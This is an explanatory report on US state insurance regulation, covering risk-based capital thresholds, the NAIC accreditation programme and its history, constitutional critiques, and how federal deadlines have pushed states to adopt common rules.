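An insurer's capital is roughly what would be left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Old solvency laws often required a fixed minimum dollar amount of capital, which took little account of the company's size or risk. Since the 1990s the NAIC has instead used risk-based capital, with separate formulas for life, health, and property and casualty insurers.

The formula for a property and casualty insurer like Prairie is:

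R0 + √(R1² + R2² + R3² + R4² + R5² + Rcat²)

Each term is an amount in dollars. Regulators calculate most of them by multiplying figures from the annual statement by set percentages, so a risky investment adds more to the total than a safe bond of the same value. Prairie's amounts might look like this:

| Term | Main risk | Prairie's amount |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Losses at insurance subsidiaries and from guarantees to others | $30 million |
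| R1 | Losses on bonds and similar investments | $20 million |
| R2 | Falls in the value of shares and property | $30 million |
| R3 | Failure of reinsurers and others to pay what they owe | $20 million |
| R4 | Reserves that are too low for past claims | $120 million |
| R5 | Prices that are too low for new policies | $80 million |
| Rcat | Hurricanes and earthquakes | $80 million |

These amounts add up to $380 million, but the formula gives a lower total because Prairie is unlikely to suffer the worst outcome on every risk in the same year. The squares of the last six amounts add up to 28,900, and the square root of that is 170. Adding R0 gives a total of $200 million. The full formula also has a small charge for operational risk, which this example omits. Half of the total, or $100 million, is Prairie's "authorised control level".

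Regulators compare Prairie's actual capital with this level. Suppose that the company starts with $320 million, or 320 per cent of the authorised control level, and then has several terrible years. Under the NAIC's model law on risk-based capital, it would pass through four stages, assuming for simplicity that the control level stays at $100 million:

| Prairie's capital | Threshold crossed | What follows |
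|---|---|---|
| $185 million | Company action level (200%) | Prairie must send Iowa a plan for restoring its capital, normally within 45 days |
| $130 million | Regulatory action level (150%) | Prairie must submit a plan, and the commissioner must carry out any examination or analysis that seems necessary and order corrections |
| $85 million | Authorised control level (100%) | The commissioner may take control of Prairie |
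| $60 million | Mandatory control level (70%) | The commissioner must take control of Prairie, but may wait up to 90 days if it is likely to recover in that time |

A company can also get an early warning while it is still above 200 per cent. If Prairie had $240 million in capital but its claims and expenses exceeded 120 per cent of its premiums, it would fail a trend test and have to submit a plan as if it had crossed the first threshold. A property and casualty insurer that has stopped selling policies may be able to keep paying old claims under supervision, even below 70 per cent.

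At $60 million, Prairie's accounts would still show more assets than debts. The law requires Iowa to step in before the money is gone, because delay can make a failure much more expensive. Vaughan explained in the NAIC article that the owners of a failing insurer have a reason to gamble, because they keep the profits if the gamble works, while policyholders and guaranty funds bear most of the losses if it does not. Vaughan cited a study by Grace, Klein and Phillips of almost 250 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1986 and 1999. Those with less capital relative to their debts cost more to wind up, which is consistent with weak companies taking bigger risks.

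The fixed thresholds also make it harder for a commissioner to put off an unpleasant decision. Closing an insurer that is a big local employer is politically difficult, and there is always some chance that it will recover. Below 150 per cent the commissioner must act, and below 70 per cent has very little choice.

The thresholds are only as reliable as the accounts they are based on. If Prairie reports $240 million in capital but has set aside $60 million too little for claims, it actually has about $180 million and should already have submitted a plan. The same mistake makes R4 too small, which understates the required capital as well. This is why examiners spend so much effort on reserves.

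Other critics often describe the formula as less sophisticated than the capital rules for banks and poorly suited to conglomerates with many kinds of business, according to *The Role of Federal Government in Insurance Regulation*. The accounting rules behind it also make less use of current market prices than ordinary American accounting does. These are real limitations, but the formula's main purpose is to identify weak insurers early enough for regulators to act, which doesn't require ranking healthy ones precisely.

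### Insurers' own risk assessments

A standard formula cannot cover everything that might go wrong at a particular company, so large insurers must also conduct an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment every year. The requirement generally applies to insurers with at least $500 million in annual premiums or in groups with at least $1 billion, so Prairie would have to complete one. In its summary report, Prairie would describe how it manages risk, assess its exposure to its main risks in normal and difficult conditions, and explain whether the group has enough capital.

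Examiners use the report to decide where to look and to avoid repeating work the company has already done well. The NAIC also warns them to understand the limits of a company's own risk assessments. Managers who have overlooked a danger will probably leave it out of their report, and no fixed capital threshold forces the regulator to act on what the report contains.

These assessments could cover an insurer's dependence on AI. Regulators are also developing a separate tool for examining AI systems. They intend to use it within existing examinations, according to a January 2026 account by the national organisation of life and health guaranty funds (NOLHGA, 2026).

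California insurers must now assess how AI, cyber threats, climate change and other risks could affect their financial strength over the coming decades, and tell the regulator how they are preparing. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that Commissioner Ricardo Lara has finalised the rule, and that companies with more than $50 million in annual premiums nationwide face additional requirements. When Lara proposed the rule in June, the California Department of Insurance's *Resilience is a global responsibility* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in any state and said it would cover planning for 2030, 2040 and 2050.

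AI became more prominent as the rule developed. An early draft, the California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), listed large datasets, data quality and cyber security among the risks from new technology but did not mention AI by name. It would have required insurers to keep their analysis ready for examiners. The department said in its *Invitation to Prenotice Public Discussion on Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025) that it wanted to clarify what information about emerging risks it would consider in future financial examinations.

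The rule may improve planning, but forecasts about AI in 2050 will be very speculative, so a regulator will find them hard to dispute. The draft also asked insurers to analyse their long-term capital needs but set no specific capital charge for AI, so an insurer could comply by documenting a risk and doing little about it.

Prairie would probably not have to comply, regardless of how many policies it sells in Los Angeles, because the draft and the June proposal both applied to California-based insurers and Prairie's home state is Iowa. The rule's future is also somewhat uncertain because Lara's successor, Jane Kim, plans to review his insurance reforms, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026).

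## Why does one state rely on another's supervision?

When Iowa finishes examining Prairie Casualty, regulators in the forty-nine other states where it sells policies must decide whether to trust the result. They did not choose Iowa's examiners or set the examiners' budget. If the examiners miss a serious problem, policyholders in Texas and Florida could lose money along with those in Iowa.

The NAIC accredits state insurance departments that meet common standards for supervising insurers' finances. The NAIC's *Accreditation* (2023) describes the programme as a form of peer review that lets states rely on an insurer's home regulator for a baseline level of oversight. Accreditation covers solvency but not market conduct, so an accredited department may still police sales and claims poorly.

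Accreditation matters because of state examination laws. Under the NAIC's model law, a commissioner may accept another state's examination report instead of conducting a new examination, but generally only if that state's department was accredited at the time.

### The insolvencies of the 1980s

Several large property and casualty insurers failed in the 1980s, including Mission Insurance and Transit Casualty. Congress began an inquiry in May 1988. Its investigators blamed reckless and sometimes fraudulent managers, but also the state regulators who had failed to stop them.

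Randall lists weaknesses found in state insurance regulation. Most states did not require independent audits of insurers' annual statements or an actuary's certificate that reserves were adequate. In half the states, no actuaries took part in field examinations. Examiners often looked only at the licensed company and ignored its affiliates, its parent and the agents who ran parts of its business. On average, states spent only about 5 per cent of the taxes they collected on premiums on insurance regulation.

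The NAIC began designing the programme that September, partly to head off a federal regulator. It adopted the standards in June 1989 and a formal certification process in June 1990.

### The four parts of the standards

The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) groups the standards into four parts:

| Part | Subject | Examples of what a state needs |
|---|---|---|
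| A | Laws and regulations | Power to examine insurers at any time; risk-based capital; yearly outside audits; a guaranty fund |
| B | Regulatory practice | Enough qualified analysts and examiners; priority for weak companies; prompt action on bad findings |
| C | Staffing and organisation | Training; minimum qualifications; the ability to keep good staff; comparable standards for contractors |
| D | Licensing and changes of control | Careful review of new insurers, insurers that want to change their home state, and people who want to buy an insurer |

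Part A contains 22 standards for ordinary insurers. Many of them name an NAIC model law but let a state adopt a "substantially similar" one. Others require only a regulatory framework on the subject, and a state can sometimes comply through a regulation or an administrative practice instead of a statute. One standard requires insurers to follow the NAIC's accounting manual and its later revisions, so accreditation also helps keep incorporation by reference in place across the country.

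Part B is more flexible because departments differ in size and in the companies they supervise. A department with good software might automate much of its analysis, for example, while another relies on experienced staff.

### How the NAIC reviews a department

Each department has a full review every five years. About a year beforehand, a preliminary review checks for weaknesses in the department's financial analysis and examinations. The department then completes a detailed self-evaluation, and the NAIC's lawyers compare the state's laws with Part A.

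The NAIC pays a team of consultants by the hour to review the department's work. According to the NAIC's manual, the team normally has three members if the state is home to 20 or fewer multistate insurers and eight if it is home to more than 100. At least one member should be a former senior regulator. The state can object to individual members.

Each consultant usually gets two analysis files and one examination file. The sample should include a healthy insurer, a troubled one and one that has failed in the past five years, if the state has them. Two senior officials must sign a statement that nobody will alter the files after learning which ones the team has picked. The consultants then spend three to five days interviewing the commissioner and staff. They try to establish whether the department noticed troubled insurers early enough and responded well.

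The consultants make separate recommendations on financial analysis, examinations, the department's procedures and licensing. "Recommendation A" means that other states should be able to rely on the department's work with no extra follow-up. If the consultants cannot say this, they give "Recommendation B" and explain why. A department that receives a B can still keep its accreditation.

The NAIC's Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Committee, whose members are state regulators, makes the final decision. It meets in closed session, which the NAIC says is needed to protect confidential information about states and insurers. The committee can overrule the consultants if it gives reasons based on the standards. It can also demand a corrective action plan, put the state on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. A state keeps its full status while it appeals a suspension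 or revocation, and the NAIC announces the penalty only if the state loses its appeal or doesn't file one.

Probation is even less visible. A state on probation is still accredited. The NAIC's procedures call for a press release or other public recognition when a state keeps its accreditation, but they do not require an announcement that the state is on probation. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell a department that passed easily from one that nearly failed.

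Between full reviews, each department updates its self-evaluation every year, and NAIC staff summarise it for the committee. The committee can also order a special review if it learns of a problem.

### How a model law becomes a standard

The NAIC can make a model law a condition of accreditation, which gives legislatures a much stronger reason to enact it, but the process is slow. If the committee first discussed a model in spring 2027, it would hear public testimony that summer, and the full membership would vote in the autumn. A year of public comment would begin in January 2028. The committee would hold another hearing in summer 2029, the membership would vote a final time that autumn, and the standard would take effect in January 2032.

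Supporters have to explain how the model relates to solvency, how many states already have it and, if possible, what it would cost. Each final vote requires a 60 per cent majority, lower than the two-thirds the NAIC needs to adopt a model law in the first place. If a state misses the deadline, the committee can ask it to explain why, what opposition it expects, and how it will protect policyholders until the law passes.

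In the early 1990s, states had deadlines of only two years. Randall reports that legislators called these unrealistic because an average bill took three years to pass and the Texas legislature met only every other year. The NAIC adopted the longer process in 1998.

Changes to the manuals have no minimum waiting period and can happen much faster. A legislature therefore gets at least four years to consider a new model law, but may get far less warning of a change to a manual its statutes already incorporate.

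### The GAO's early criticism

Congress soon asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to assess the programme. GAO's *Assessment of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (1991) concluded that the NAIC lacked the authority to make states adopt and enforce its standards. By then the NAIC had accredited only Florida and New York, based on half-page reports.

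In April 1992 Richard Fogel of the GAO told a House subcommittee that reviewers were interpreting vague standards generously. One state had not examined some of its largest insurers for eight to ten years, yet the reviewers rated its examination resources better than "acceptable". The NAIC replied that this state analysed insurers' filings well enough to make up for the delay. Another accredited state required life insurers of any size to have only $300,000 in capital and $300,000 in initial surplus.

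Fogel also objected that reviewers checked whether departments had the right powers but seldom asked how the departments used them. One review team accepted a department's staffing partly because the department had advertised for seven more examiners.

The GAO's next testimony, *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' Accreditation Program Continues to Exhibit Fundamental Problems* (1993), credited the programme with pushing some states to improve. But it found that seven of the ten states accredited in 1992 had generally failed to follow the NAIC's examination handbook in areas crucial to monitoring solvency. The NAIC had also accredited Iowa, Texas, North Dakota and Minnesota on the condition that each face another on-site review within a year, but announced all four as fully accredited without disclosing the condition.

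When the NAIC did try to be strict, it backed down. According to regulators, the parent company of Baldwin-United had drained its insurance subsidiaries to service its own debt. In 1986 the NAIC therefore tightened its model law on the dividends an insurer can pay its parent without the regulator's approval. The limit had been the greater of 10 per cent of the insurer's surplus (roughly its capital) and its yearly profit, and it became the lesser of the two. For an insurer with $200 million in surplus and $50 million in profit, the limit would fall from $50 million to $20 million.

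In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to adopt the stricter wording exactly. Insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, and the NAIC agreed to accept eight alternatives. Six states that already had the strict rule then adopted or considered weaker language. A lenient national standard can apparently lead strict states to relax their rules, even if it improves the rules in weaker states.

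### What a state loses without accreditation

A department that loses accreditation keeps all its legal powers. The penalty falls on its insurers, because other states can no longer simply accept its examination reports. If Iowa lost its accreditation, Prairie might have to pay for several more examinations. Prairie might also move its legal home to Nebraska, and Iowa would lose jobs and tax revenue. The NAIC expected insurers to lobby their legislatures to keep their states accredited. It told Congress that it did "not view these standards as voluntary", in testimony that Randall quotes.

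The penalty took effect in January 1994 and was weaker than it sounded. A former Vermont commissioner called the sanctions "window-dressing". An accredited state could still accept an unaccredited state's report if an accredited department had supervised the examination, or if one examiner from an accredited department had taken part and stated under oath that the work met that department's standards. Critics expected nearly every joint examination of a large insurer to include such an examiner. Some unaccredited states also scheduled examinations just before the deadline to postpone the problem for a year.

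### New York's sixteen years outside

New York soon tested whether a large state could do without accreditation. The NAIC accredited New York in December 1990 but suspended its accreditation in March 1993 because the state had not adopted several required laws or regulations. At the same meeting, the committee considered withdrawing accreditation from Florida and Wisconsin but decided not to. The GAO could not fully assess why the committee treated New York differently, because the meeting was closed and nobody had prepared minutes.

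The main obstacle was the legislature. The 2001 GAO report *The NAIC Accreditation Program Can Be Improved* explains that the legislature had declined to pass two of the required laws. A January 1994 Newsday article, whose headline began "He Just Doesn't Like Being Told What to Do", blamed State Senator Velella for blocking the insurance rules.

New York also threatened to retaliate. Under a provision reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Reciprocal provisions as to taxes, license fees, deposits, and other requirements*, if another state penalised New York insurers because their regulator lacked NAIC accreditation, New York's superintendent had to impose the same penalties on every insurer from that state. For example, if Ohio had ordered extra examinations of New York insurers on these grounds, New York would have had to order extra examinations of Ohio's insurers. The provision expired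 in March 1995.

New York returned to the programme in September 2009, after about sixteen and a half years outside it. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported 19 years without accreditation, but this overlooks the state's first period in the programme. Eric Dinallo, its former superintendent, had said that a key reason for the absence was the lack of a statute on risk-based capital. New York passed one only in 2008. The missing statute probably explains why the state stayed out better than why it left, since the NAIC was still working on a more specific capital standard months after the suspension.

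There is little public evidence that this hurt New York much. Its insurers risked duplicate examinations, but the exception for joint examinations would have limited the number, and other states had good reason to avoid a dispute. The NAIC's *State Insurance Regulation* (2025) ranks New York first for the number of insurers based there and second for total premiums. Those figures are for 2024, so some companies may have left earlier, but a large exodus seems unlikely.

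The harm to the NAIC is easier to see. PropertyCasualty360 noted that New York's absence had long seemed to undermine the goal of national uniformity. Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners' Group* reported that the NAIC's president, Roger Sevigny, welcomed the state back and called accreditation the "cornerstone of solvency regulation". New York, one of the country's most important insurance regulators, had until then operated without accreditation for most of the programme's history.

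### Later improvements and the Frankel fraud

The programme had improved a great deal by 2001, when the GAO counted 47 accredited states. Since 1996, reviewers had looked more closely at how departments used their powers and had read files on troubled and failed insurers. State departments employed 471 financial analysts in 2000, up from 165 in 1990. *State Insurance Regulation* (Hillman, 2002), another GAO statement to Congress, described "considerable progress" towards uniform financial oversight.

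Failures also fell, from 276 in 1986–1992 to 109 in 1993–2000. Regulators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pressure Mounts to Curb Insurance Industry Guard* had already credited the NAIC's programmes with reducing major failures. They may be partly right, but the GAO cautioned that several factors had probably contributed.

Martin Frankel's fraud showed how much an accreditation review could still miss. Frankel secretly controlled a trust that bought small insurers and looted about $200 million from them. Regulators in Tennessee, Mississippi and other states failed to uncover the scheme for nearly eight years, until May 1999. The NAIC had accredited both Tennessee and Mississippi in 1994, while the fraud was under way.

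Consultants who reviewed Tennessee again in February 2000 knew about the fraud but still gave the department good marks for examinations, partly because its latest examination had discovered the theft. They gave little or no weight to the two earlier examinations that had missed it. On financial analysis, the department scored 4.24 out of 5 for reporting bad findings and 1.54 for acting on them. All the elements counted equally, so its average was 2.98, just under the pass mark of 3. Three of the five reviewers gave it passing scores.

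The NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March 2000 and reinstated it in September. Mississippi kept its accreditation. The leader of the team that reviewed its insurance department had found "no serious failing" in five years of the department's analysis of an insurer whose assets had been missing for much of that time.

The reviewers had also ignored how the states let Frankel's trust buy the insurers, because the programme had no standards for judging a department's work on licensing or changes of ownership. Part D now provides those standards, but reviewers can base their recommendations only on filings received after 1 January 2022. The NAIC has fixed some of the other problems. The size of a review team now depends on the number of insurers, and reviewers look at a small sample of older examinations as well as recent ones. The choice between Recommendations A and B is also a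 more direct test of whether other states can rely on the department than an average score was.

### What it means that every state is accredited

The NAIC cannot make law, yet it has now accredited all fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In 1992, according to Fogel, 32 states still lacked the NAIC's model regulation on insurers in hazardous financial condition. Accredited states now need that regulation or something close to it, as well as similar rules on capital, audits, reserves and examinations.

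Universal accreditation is much weaker evidence that every department does its job well. If every department passes, Texas cannot use accreditation to tell a strong home regulator from a mediocre one. The GAO found that 99 reviews had led to only two suspensions by July 2001, although the NAIC suspended New York and West Virginia for other reasons.

A low failure rate could mean that departments prepare well, since they know the standards and now get a preliminary review and time to correct mistakes. It could also mean that commissioners are reluctant to fail one another. The GAO pointed out that commissioners write the standards, run the departments under review and judge the results. Suspending a state with many national insurers would also make more work for them, because they could no longer rely on its examinations. The deliberations are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much these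 motives matter.

Accreditation is probably best understood as a minimum standard. It gives Texas regulators good reason to think that Iowa has the necessary laws, a trained staff and a recent outside review, but it doesn't guarantee that Iowa's examiners will find the next fraud.

### Is the system constitutional?

The GAO worried in 1991 that the NAIC had too little power over the states. In 2018 Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the states had delegated so much power to the NAIC that they violated their own constitutions, all of which limit the delegation of lawmaking power. Schwarcz attributed the violation to three features of the arrangement that reinforce one another.

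**The NAIC is a private body that writes binding rules.** State legislatures did not create it and do not control or fund it. No law requires it to give the public notice of a new rule or a chance to comment, even when a state statute will make the rule binding on insurers. Courts are generally more suspicious of delegations to private bodies than to public agencies.

Defenders can reply that the NAIC's voting members are all public officials. But the NAIC itself had trouble deciding whether it was a public body. According to Randall, its general counsel called it a private trade organisation in 1995, while its members concluded that year that it had some characteristics of a group of public officials and some of an instrumentality of the states. The NAIC also invites comments and holds hearings on new accreditation standards, but it wrote the procedures for doing so and can change them.

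A column in the trade magazine Rough Notes adds that states have adopted the NAIC's reporting forms, and changes to them, since the 1870s. This long history might make a court hesitate to upset the practice, though it does not make the practice lawful. It also suggests that states found the practice useful long before accreditation put pressure on them.

**No court or public agency routinely reviews the NAIC's manuals.** Schwarcz contrasts the NAIC with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes accounting rules under the oversight of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. State commissioners, however, help write the NAIC's manuals and can issue regulations that depart from them.

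In his 2019 presentation *What Should Define the Future of Insurance Regulation?*, Schwarcz considers this insufficient because the commissioners are not independent of the NAIC. He thinks they may benefit from complicated accounting rules, which make their expertise more valuable and have given the NAIC more material to sell. He presents this as a possible bias, and it would be hard to show that it shaped any particular rule. But the lack of independent review is a weakness even if the commissioners' motives are good.

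**Accreditation stops legislatures from taking the power back.** A state must incorporate the NAIC's manuals into its law to be accredited, and accredited states may defer only to other accredited states. Schwarcz reasons that legislatures therefore have no real choice, because a state that removed the manuals would lose accreditation, and its insurers would then move elsewhere to avoid scrutiny in every state where they sold policies.

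States still decide whether to enact the NAIC's models, as ThinkAdvisor noted in its report on a 2018 panel where Schwarcz called the system coercive. In 1991, the GAO treated this as a reason to doubt the NAIC's strength, because a legislature could revoke any authority it had given up. Legislatures can still do that, but their states now have more to lose. When only two states were accredited, being outside the programme was almost no disadvantage. A state that left today would be the only one whose examinations the others could not readily accept.

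New York's long absence makes Schwarcz's claim too strong for the largest states. Schwarcz acknowledges in the presentation that an insurer changing its home state must also move its principal place of business, so companies would probably not leave at once. A small state whose insurers sell mostly elsewhere would be in a much weaker position than New York was. Schwarcz seems right about the pressure on most legislatures.

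It is less clear whether that pressure makes the system unconstitutional, and courts in different states could disagree. *Amica* gives Schwarcz some support, because Colorado's highest court rejected the argument that a legislature's right to opt out afterwards cured an improper delegation. But that decision depended on a conflict between the rule and a statute, while most NAIC manuals fill in details that a statute has deliberately left to them.

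Schwarcz would keep national standards because he thinks they prevent a "race to the bottom". He proposes that states use an interstate compact to create a public body, independent of both the NAIC and the commissioners, to review any NAIC text that has the force of law. This would answer much of his second objection without making fifty legislatures debate accounting rules. Getting every state to enact the compact would be difficult, because the commissioners would be asking for a check on themselves and California, Florida and New York still have not joined the existing Insurance Compact.

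## How much has federal pressure shaped the system?

State insurance regulators have often made their largest joint reforms while Congress considered replacing them. Webel describes a cycle that began in the 1950s, in which Congress investigates state regulation, the states change it, and Congress loses interest until the next problem. In the late 1960s, for example, car insurer failures prompted a proposal for a federal guarantee of insurance claims, and many states set up their own guaranty funds during the 1970s. Schacht and colleagues also observed that state regulation changed after each congressional review.

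Federal threats since 1988 have ranged from a general warning to a fixed deadline with a penalty, and states have complied most fully when they faced both a deadline and a penalty. The timing of the reforms does not prove that the threats caused them, since insurers and regulators had other reasons to want common rules.

### The inquiry into insurer failures

Representative John Dingell, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the report *Failed Promises* in 1990, after an inquiry that began in May 1988. The officials winding up Mission Insurance expected its failure to cost the public $1.6 billion, and those handling Transit Casualty put its losses at $3 billion to $4 billion. Dingell's investigators called state regulation "seriously deficient". They found that states examined insurers too rarely, shared too little information and knew little about foreign reinsurers,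 which insure other insurers. The report discussed federal solutions but gave the states no deadline.

The states responded with accreditation. The NAIC had adopted its standards before the report came out, so it was reacting more to the investigation than to the report's conclusions. Accreditation went slowly at first. Webel counts ten accredited states at the end of 1992, while the GAO's figures imply at least twelve.

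Dingell's second report, *Wishful Thinking* (1994), concluded that the NAIC lacked the authority to keep its promises. The committee's minority wanted to strengthen state regulation instead of replacing it, but even they suggested that Congress might need to set minimum standards or approve an interstate compact.

The pressure eased in 1995, after control of the House changed hands, but accreditation survived. By then, other states penalised those that stayed out, so the programme no longer depended on Congress. Federal pressure therefore explains the start of accreditation better than its survival.

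### The deadline for licensing agents

In November 1999 Congress made a much more precise threat in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. An agent who sold insurance in several states needed a licence from each one, and the forms and training requirements often differed. As GAO's *Insurance Reciprocity and Uniformity* (2009) explains, at least 29 jurisdictions had to pass uniform or reciprocal licensing laws within three years. Otherwise, federal law would override some state licensing rules and a new national association would set standards for agents working across state lines.

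The states chose reciprocity because it required fewer changes. A reciprocal state had to license any agent in good standing at home who sent an application, proof of the home licence and a fee. It also had to accept the home state's continuing education. The NAIC adopted a model law in January 2000, two months after the Act passed. By August 2002 it had provisionally found 35 states in compliance, Insurance Journal (2002) reported. The count at the deadline was 38, enough to keep the national association from being created. Two earlier NAIC models on licensing agents had not produced uniform laws, according to the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers' *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB to Now* (2014).

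After the deadline, the states made slower progress. The NAIC had certified the states itself, and when it updated its test in 2011, only 39 states and the District of Columbia passed. Eleven states failed, including California, Florida, New York and Texas, and seven of the eleven had previously qualified. The NAIC also wrote 42 "uniform" licensing standards, but about 17 did not set one requirement for all states. One of these let each state set its own policy on retaking a failed exam.

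The Council argued that states were not fully reciprocal "because they do not have to be". It represents brokers, who pay for duplicate licences, and about 5,000 licensed people at one member firm held 76,100 licences. The Council was also lobbying for a new federal licensing bill, so it had a reason to stress the states' failings. But state regulators supported the bill too, which suggests they doubted they could achieve full reciprocity alone.

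Some states had good reasons not to comply. In March 2009, only 17 states ran full criminal checks, using fingerprints, on people applying to sell insurance. Some of those states would not automatically license agents from states without such checks because they thought doing so would weaken protection for their own residents. A count of compliant states records such a refusal as a failure, even when the state's own rule is better.

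### The Dodd-Frank Act

After the government rescued the insurance group AIG in 2008, Congress had another chance to create a federal insurance regulator. Instead, it set up the Federal Insurance Office within the Treasury through the Dodd-Frank Act (2010). The office can collect information from insurers and issue subpoenas, but it does not license or supervise them. It also helps negotiate "covered agreements" with other countries on insurance regulation, which do not need congressional approval. If a state rule conflicts with such an agreement and treats a foreign insurer worse than an American one, the office can declare the rule preempted.

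Dodd-Frank also requires states to defer to an insurer's home state on reinsurance. When Prairie Casualty pays a reinsurer to take on part of its risk, Iowa, its home state, may give it "credit" for the reinsurance, which lowers the capital Prairie must hold. If the home state is accredited and allows the credit, no other state can deny it. New York, for example, cannot make Prairie hold more capital because it objects to a reinsurance contract that Iowa accepts.

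States did not have to enact this rule or meet a deadline, because federal law bound them all directly. The rule also gave legal weight to the NAIC's private accreditation programme. If a state lost its accreditation, its insurers could now face disputes over reinsurance as well as extra examinations.

A smaller provision of Dodd-Frank offers some of the best evidence that penalties matter. States had to join a national online system for licensing surplus lines agents or risk losing the licence fees. These agents sell policies from insurers that the state has not licensed, usually to cover uncommon risks. By January 2014, 49 states were using the system to license resident surplus lines agents, but only 42 used it for ordinary resident agents, for whom there was no such penalty. The seven that used it only for surplus lines included California, Florida and New York.

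This comparison involves the same states and computer system at the same time, so it rules out many other explanations. It isn't perfect, because surplus lines agents are a specialised group whose licences may have been easier to move online.

### The agreement with the European Union

American regulators used to require foreign reinsurers to hold collateral in the United States for all the risk they took on from American insurers. Foreign governments and companies called this unfair, since even a very strong reinsurer had to tie up its money. The NAIC revised its model law in 2011 so that states could ask for much less collateral from reinsurers they considered sound. Only 32 states had adopted the change by May 2016, according to *The Role of Federal Government in Insurance Regulation*.

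On 22 September 2017 the United States signed a covered agreement with the EU. It gave the states five years to stop requiring collateral from EU reinsurers that met certain financial conditions. States that didn't comply risked preemption. In return, the EU would no longer require American reinsurers to have a local office and would largely leave supervision of American groups' worldwide capital to American regulators. A similar agreement with the United Kingdom followed in 2018.

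Trade groups for life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and reinsurers welcomed the agreement. The NAIC opposed it at first, mainly because the EU had not formally recognised American regulation as equivalent to its own. The NAIC then spent more than a year rewriting its model to comply.

The federal government and the EU influenced the wording too. In December 2018 the NAIC's members postponed a vote on a draft after hearing from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative. The NAIC's *Project History* (2019) records that the draft let commissioners judge whether an EU country was honouring the agreement and impose any other requirements they thought relevant. The European Commission objected in a series of letters, and the NAIC removed both powers for EU reinsurers. The members adopted the revised model in June 2019.

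Eleven states had passed laws based on it by July 2020. The Federal Insurance Office had to begin reviewing state laws by March 2021, and by that June 39 jurisdictions had the law, according to the NAIC (2021). Some legislatures stated their reasons openly. For example, the Hawaii Legislature's *Act 28* (2022) warns that states will face preemption if they do not carry out the reforms. With less than two months to go, *The Clock Is Ticking On Credit For Reinsurance* (2022), from the life insurers' trade body ACLI, urged the remaining states to act.

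All 56 jurisdictions had adopted the necessary rules by 22 September 2022, according to NAIC's *Covered Agreement* (2025). The Federal Insurance Office's *2023 Preemption Report* (2023) states that the office found no conflicting state measures and preempted nothing.

Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, a state could safely ignore the deadline once 29 others had acted. The EU agreement instead put each state's own law at risk, which probably helps explain why every state complied. In both cases, states could keep their authority by passing a suitable law. The ten-year block on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025 did not give them that option.

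### How model laws fare without a deadline

States have usually been slower to adopt common rules when Congress has not set a deadline:

| Measure | What states risked by not acting | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal licences for agents (2000) | A national association taking over, if too few states acted | 38 states by the November 2002 deadline |
| End of collateral for EU reinsurers (2019) | Preemption and loss of accreditation | All 56 jurisdictions by September 2022 |
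| Group capital calculation (2020) | The EU applying its own capital rules to American groups | 46 states by June 2025 |
| Lower collateral for foreign reinsurers (2011) | No specific federal penalty | 32 states by May 2016 |
| Insurance Compact (2002) | No specific federal penalty | 34 states by March 2009 |
| Market conduct model law (2004) | No specific federal penalty | One state by March 2009 |

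The two reinsurance reforms are the most useful pair to compare because they covered the same subject and came from the same organisation. Every jurisdiction adopted the later reform, which had a deadline, in a little over three years. Only 32 states had adopted the earlier one after more than four years.

Even so, the federal deadline may not be the only reason states adopted the 2019 changes. The NAIC made them a condition of accreditation from 1 September 2022, so a state that did nothing also risked losing its accreditation that month. Many legislatures had already accepted the principle of lower collateral, which may have made the second reform easier to pass.

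The market conduct model is a weaker comparison. According to the GAO, the NAIC said the model failed because it would have restricted how states regulated their markets. A law that regulators disliked this much might have struggled even with a deadline. The Insurance Compact also faced some federal pressure, since its founders worried about preemption. Industry officials said California and Florida stayed out of the compact because they considered their own standards stricter.

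### Would states have converged anyway?

Insurers and regulators both gain from common rules, so regulators might have adopted many of them without a federal threat. A national insurer saves money by filing one form instead of fifty, and regulators can compare companies more easily. George Miller, the NAIC's founder, argued in 1871 that each new insurance department brought its own forms and rules, which raised insurers' expenses and used up money that protected policyholders.

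This explanation clearly accounts for some of the system. The commissioners agreed on their first standard annual statement after *Paul v. Virginia* had made federal regulation unlikely. More recently, all fifty states chose to process out-of-state agents' licences through the national online system, although Gramm-Leach-Bliley did not require this.

It works less well when a common rule would require a state to give something up. A regulator gives up very little by adopting a shared form, but reciprocity means trusting another state's judgement. The Council thought that states continued to differ because they preferred their own methods or did not trust other states to do the job properly. It considered this especially true of California, Florida and New York, whose departments are much larger than most.

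Those states had an outsized influence on an attempt to simplify licences for insurance agencies, a change one regulator had called "low hanging fruit". The NAIC's task force cut the plan to a short list of reforms, and in late 2012 the large states led objections that blocked even those. Agencies stood to save money, but this did not persuade the regulators who would have had to change their rules.

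The two explanations are also hard to separate because Congress is most likely to step in where companies are already lobbying for uniformity, as brokers did on licensing and reinsurers did on collateral. The same companies can then press state legislatures to comply. A federal deadline may therefore work partly by giving these companies a date and a convincing argument to use in their lobbying.

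The evidence suggests that states can agree on shared forms and databases without a threat from Congress, but that federal deadlines speed up adoption considerably when legislatures have to pass a law or large states have to trust smaller ones. This evidence comes from only a few episodes, most of which involved more than one kind of pressure, so it cannot show how much of the difference the deadlines made. Adoption counts also do not measure whether the resulting rules protected policyholders better.

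Federal politicians now disagree about whether to put more or less pressure on the states. In September 2026, the NAIC defended its oversight of insurers' private credit investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn and three colleagues have reintroduced a bill to abolish the Federal Insurance Office (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Restore State Authority Over Insurance*, 2026).

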